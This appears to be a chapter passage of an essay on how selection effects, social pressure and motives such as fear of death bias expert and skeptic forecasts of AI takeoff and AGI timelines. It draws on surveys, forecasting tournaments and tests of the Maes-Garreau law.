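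Garfinkel later conceded that he hadn't adequately explained how to weigh his evidence against Yudkowsky's long experience and early insights. He still thought that being first to an idea doesn't make someone the best judge of whether it is true.

Yudkowsky's record is a good reason to discount his confidence about takeoff and a weaker reason to reject the kind of takeoff he expects. His prediction that a team in a basement would build powerful AI looks wrong, but his prediction about how such an AI would modify itself remains untested.

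### How selection changes a group's average

Suppose 900 people study the same evidence about takeoff with equal care. The evidence is ambiguous, so 300 of them expect takeoff to last two years, 300 expect ten and 300 expect fifty. People who expect a quick takeoff are more likely to think the subject deserves a career. If 30 per cent of the first group go on to work on takeoff, along with 10 per cent of the second and 2 per cent of the third, the new field has 126 members, and 90 of them (71 per cent) expect a two-year takeoff. The field's median forecast is two years, although the median of the original 900 was ten.

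Nobody in this example reasoned badly or changed their mind, so a critic who checked each member's thinking would find no mistakes. The distortion appears only when someone treats the field's median as a summary of what informed people think. The 774 people who stayed out still have a median of ten years, because losing a small group hardly changes the median of a large one.

*Superintelligence Reading Group 2* raised this selection problem about AI predictions in general, since the people who make them have usually decided that AI is worth their time. Employers and funders add to the effect, because an organisation that pays for research on takeoff probably considers it important and may be more impressed by applicants who agree. Leaders of AI companies also have products to promote and money to raise, but 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* advises against ignoring their views, because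 they see the next systems first and have been among the most accurate about recent progress.

A similar selection effect applies to arguments. Suppose there are twenty good arguments for a fast takeoff and twenty good ones against. If people who expect a fast takeoff have spent ten times as long looking for arguments as their opponents have, a newcomer might find fifteen arguments for it and three against, and reasonably conclude that the case for a fast takeoff is strong.

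Social pressure and selection also affect skeptics. In the 2025 interviews described earlier, academics said that their culture rewards criticism. An economist who wrongly predicts 30 per cent growth will look foolish, while one who wrongly predicts 2 per cent will have made the same mistake as many colleagues. Students who expect AI to change everything soon may also leave universities for AI companies, leaving the remaining academics more skeptical on average.

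Forecasting tournaments can also select for caution. Suppose one forecaster gives every dramatic event a 1 per cent chance and another gives each 5 per cent. Under the usual scoring rule, the first scores better if fewer than 3 in 100 of the events happen. Tournaments held in a quiet period could therefore identify mostly people who rarely expect dramatic change as superforecasters. This caution is useful in ordinary times, but such tournaments would not show how well it works for forecasting takeoff.

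Finally, survey results depend on who answers. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that world output would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2100. Five specialists put it at 25 per cent, but 23 specialists in a follow-up survey put it at 5 per cent. Superforecasters' answers hardly differed between the two surveys, at 2.75 per cent for 34 people and 3 per cent for 78. Five people are too few to prove anything, but their forecast alone would have made the gap between specialists and superforecasters look much wider.

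Larger surveys can have similar problems. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that machine-learning researchers first contacted in 2019 gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2060. A group who had also answered in 2016 said 2076, up from 2062 in their first answers. Those first answers were close to the 2016 survey's overall result, so the gap doesn't seem to come from skeptics being more willing to answer twice. But researchers who had become more skeptical since 2016 might have been more willing to answer again. In 2023 Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes such a bias less likely but doesn't rule it out, because people in the same group can still disagree about AI.

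### Specialists and other researchers

If selection matters, people who work directly on AGI should expect it sooner than other AI researchers do. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compared public statements, using the first year in which each person seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not. The table gives its medians for statements made since 2000. The other two columns come from an analysis of the same predictions that Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the 2012 study, carried out.

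| Group | Median date | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The AGI researchers' median forecast was 18 years earlier than that of other AI researchers, which was 50 years earlier than that of people outside both fields. The samples are tiny, with 13 statements from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers and six from each of the remaining groups. A survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute found little difference between computer scientists' forecasts and those of other academics.

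AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats these gaps as a rough upper limit on the bias. It concludes that published predictions are probably too early, by on the order of decades, because most come from the groups where selection is strongest. But it also says it is hard to rule out that AGI researchers expect AGI sooner because they know more about it. In the 2022 tournament, experts underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks less than superforecasters did, which suggests that at least some of the experts' optimism came from knowledge.

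Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, had earlier reported, to the contrary, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this result came from a spreadsheet mistake. The column they had used to identify experts recorded how each prediction was made, and "expert authority" was one of the options. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and several others were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post of the same name and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

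Researchers could separate selection from expertise by following people over time. Before students choose a field, researchers could ask them how long they expect takeoff to last, then ask them again five years later. If future AGI researchers already expected a short takeoff as students, that would be selection. If they came to expect one after entering the field, they might have learned something or started deferring to their new colleagues.

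### Motives on both sides

People on each side have also explained the other side's views by what people gain from holding them. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, proposed what he called the Maes-Garreau law, that people tend to predict exciting technologies will arrive at the latest date still within their own lifetimes. The suggested motive is fear of death, and Armstrong and Sotala compare such predictions to a "Rapture of the Nerds", in which AI arrives just in time to save the people predicting it. This resembles the older complaint that an intelligence explosion is a religious hope in technical language.

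Another possible motive, according to Garfinkel, is that pioneers become attached to their theories and want them to be both true and important. He adds that someone may have been first to an idea simply because they were more confident than the evidence allowed.

Skeptics may also have motives for their views. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that many people resist the idea of thinking machines because they like to believe humans are superior. He expected this feeling to be strongest among intellectuals, who value the power of thought most. Garfinkel criticizes Yudkowsky but thinks some people dismiss him too readily because he lacks traditional credentials.

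People may also be afraid of looking strange. Yudkowsky argued this in a 2017 essay, citing an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley in which smoke drifted into a room where people were filling in forms. Three quarters of those who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten reported it when two actors in the room ignored it. Yudkowsky thought people would react to signs of advanced AI in the same way, each waiting for somebody else to look worried first. A related charge against skeptics is *normalcy bias*, the tendency to assume that life will go on as usual despite signs that it won't. Shah had heard several machine-learning researchers dismiss AI risk as something like "that crazy stuff from Yudkowsky".

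### Forecasts and lifespans

Unlike most of these accounts, the claim about fear of death has been tested. Armstrong and Sotala found 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, and measured the gap between the predicted arrival of human-level AI and the forecaster's expected death. The gap was five years or less for only 12 of them (22 per cent). If the gaps were spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after, about 17 per cent would be that small by chance. The spreadsheet mistake doesn't affect this result, because the test didn't separate experts from non-experts.

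In a simpler check, Sotala assumed everyone would live to 80 and kept only each person's earliest prediction. Of the 46 people, 19 expected AI within their lifetimes and 27 didn't.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* looked at age instead. If everyone expected to live to 80 and predicted AI for the end of their lives, 30-year-olds would expect it in 50 years and 70-year-olds in 10. The actual correlation between age and the predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero.

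The original evidence for the law was an informal study by the computer scientist Pattie Maes. She collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds to computers, and reportedly found that the dates matched the years the forecasters would turn seventy. According to Kelly, nobody kept the data. AI Impacts points out that fear of death might affect predictions about uploading more than predictions about human-level AI, because uploading could save someone's life fairly directly.

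The same reasoning can be tested on takeoff forecasts. A 70-year-old who expects AGI in 2035 will probably need superintelligence soon afterwards to be saved from old age, but a 25-year-old can wait forty years. If fear of death shapes these forecasts, older people should expect shorter takeoffs. None of these analyses tested whether they do. The explanation also fits some people less well, such as Yudkowsky, who expects a fast takeoff to kill him.

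Another check for wishful thinking, suggested by AI Impacts, is whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. In the 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, those who expected AGI earlier were more worried about it. This is some evidence against wishful thinking in that group, although few safety leaders probably look forward to AGI without reservation.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that forecasters always put AI about twenty years away. A forecaster who does this can claim to be working on something important with little risk of being proved wrong before retirement. Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 predictions (34 per cent) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, and called this weak evidence. Because of the spreadsheet mistake, they had wrongly described the 62 as expert predictions, but in Armstrong's later analysis every group except "others"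 still favoured dates 10 to 25 years away.

### What a motive can show

Finding a motive for a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. Suppose you give a fast takeoff a 30 per cent chance, and then learn that Clara expects one. If people like her predict a fast takeoff 80 per cent of the time when it will happen and 20 per cent of the time when it won't, your estimate should rise to 63 per cent. Then you discover that she is terrified of dying and would predict one 80 per cent of the time either way. Her opinion now gives you no evidence, so your estimate should return to 30 per cent. It shouldn't fall below that, because her fear doesn't make a fast takeoff less likely.

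The opinion of a skeptic who would reject a fast takeoff whatever the evidence is also no reason to change an estimate in either direction. People can suggest a motive for almost any view of takeoff, so counting motives is unlikely to show which view is right.

A motive is a good reason to trust someone less when you are relying on their judgement and have evidence that the motive affects it. The lifespan tests found little evidence of this kind. Nobody in the debate seems to have tested whether status or fear of embarrassment affects skeptics' forecasts. There is reason to be cautious about everyone's judgement, whatever their motives, because, as Armstrong and Sotala point out, experts do best at repeated tasks with quick feedback, and forecasting takeoff involves neither repetition nor quick feedback.

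Motives matter much less when you can check the argument yourself. For predictions by non-experts, Armstrong and Sotala recommend imagining a different author, such as Warren Buffett or the Archbishop of Canterbury, and asking whether the prediction would be more or less convincing. This test works well for a calculation but less well for a judgement. Davidson's hopes and colleagues might influence which value of *r* he finds plausible, but they don't affect whether doublings get shorter when *r* is above 1. With a judgement such as the nineteen years in *AI 2027*, readers have to decide how far to trust the people who made it.
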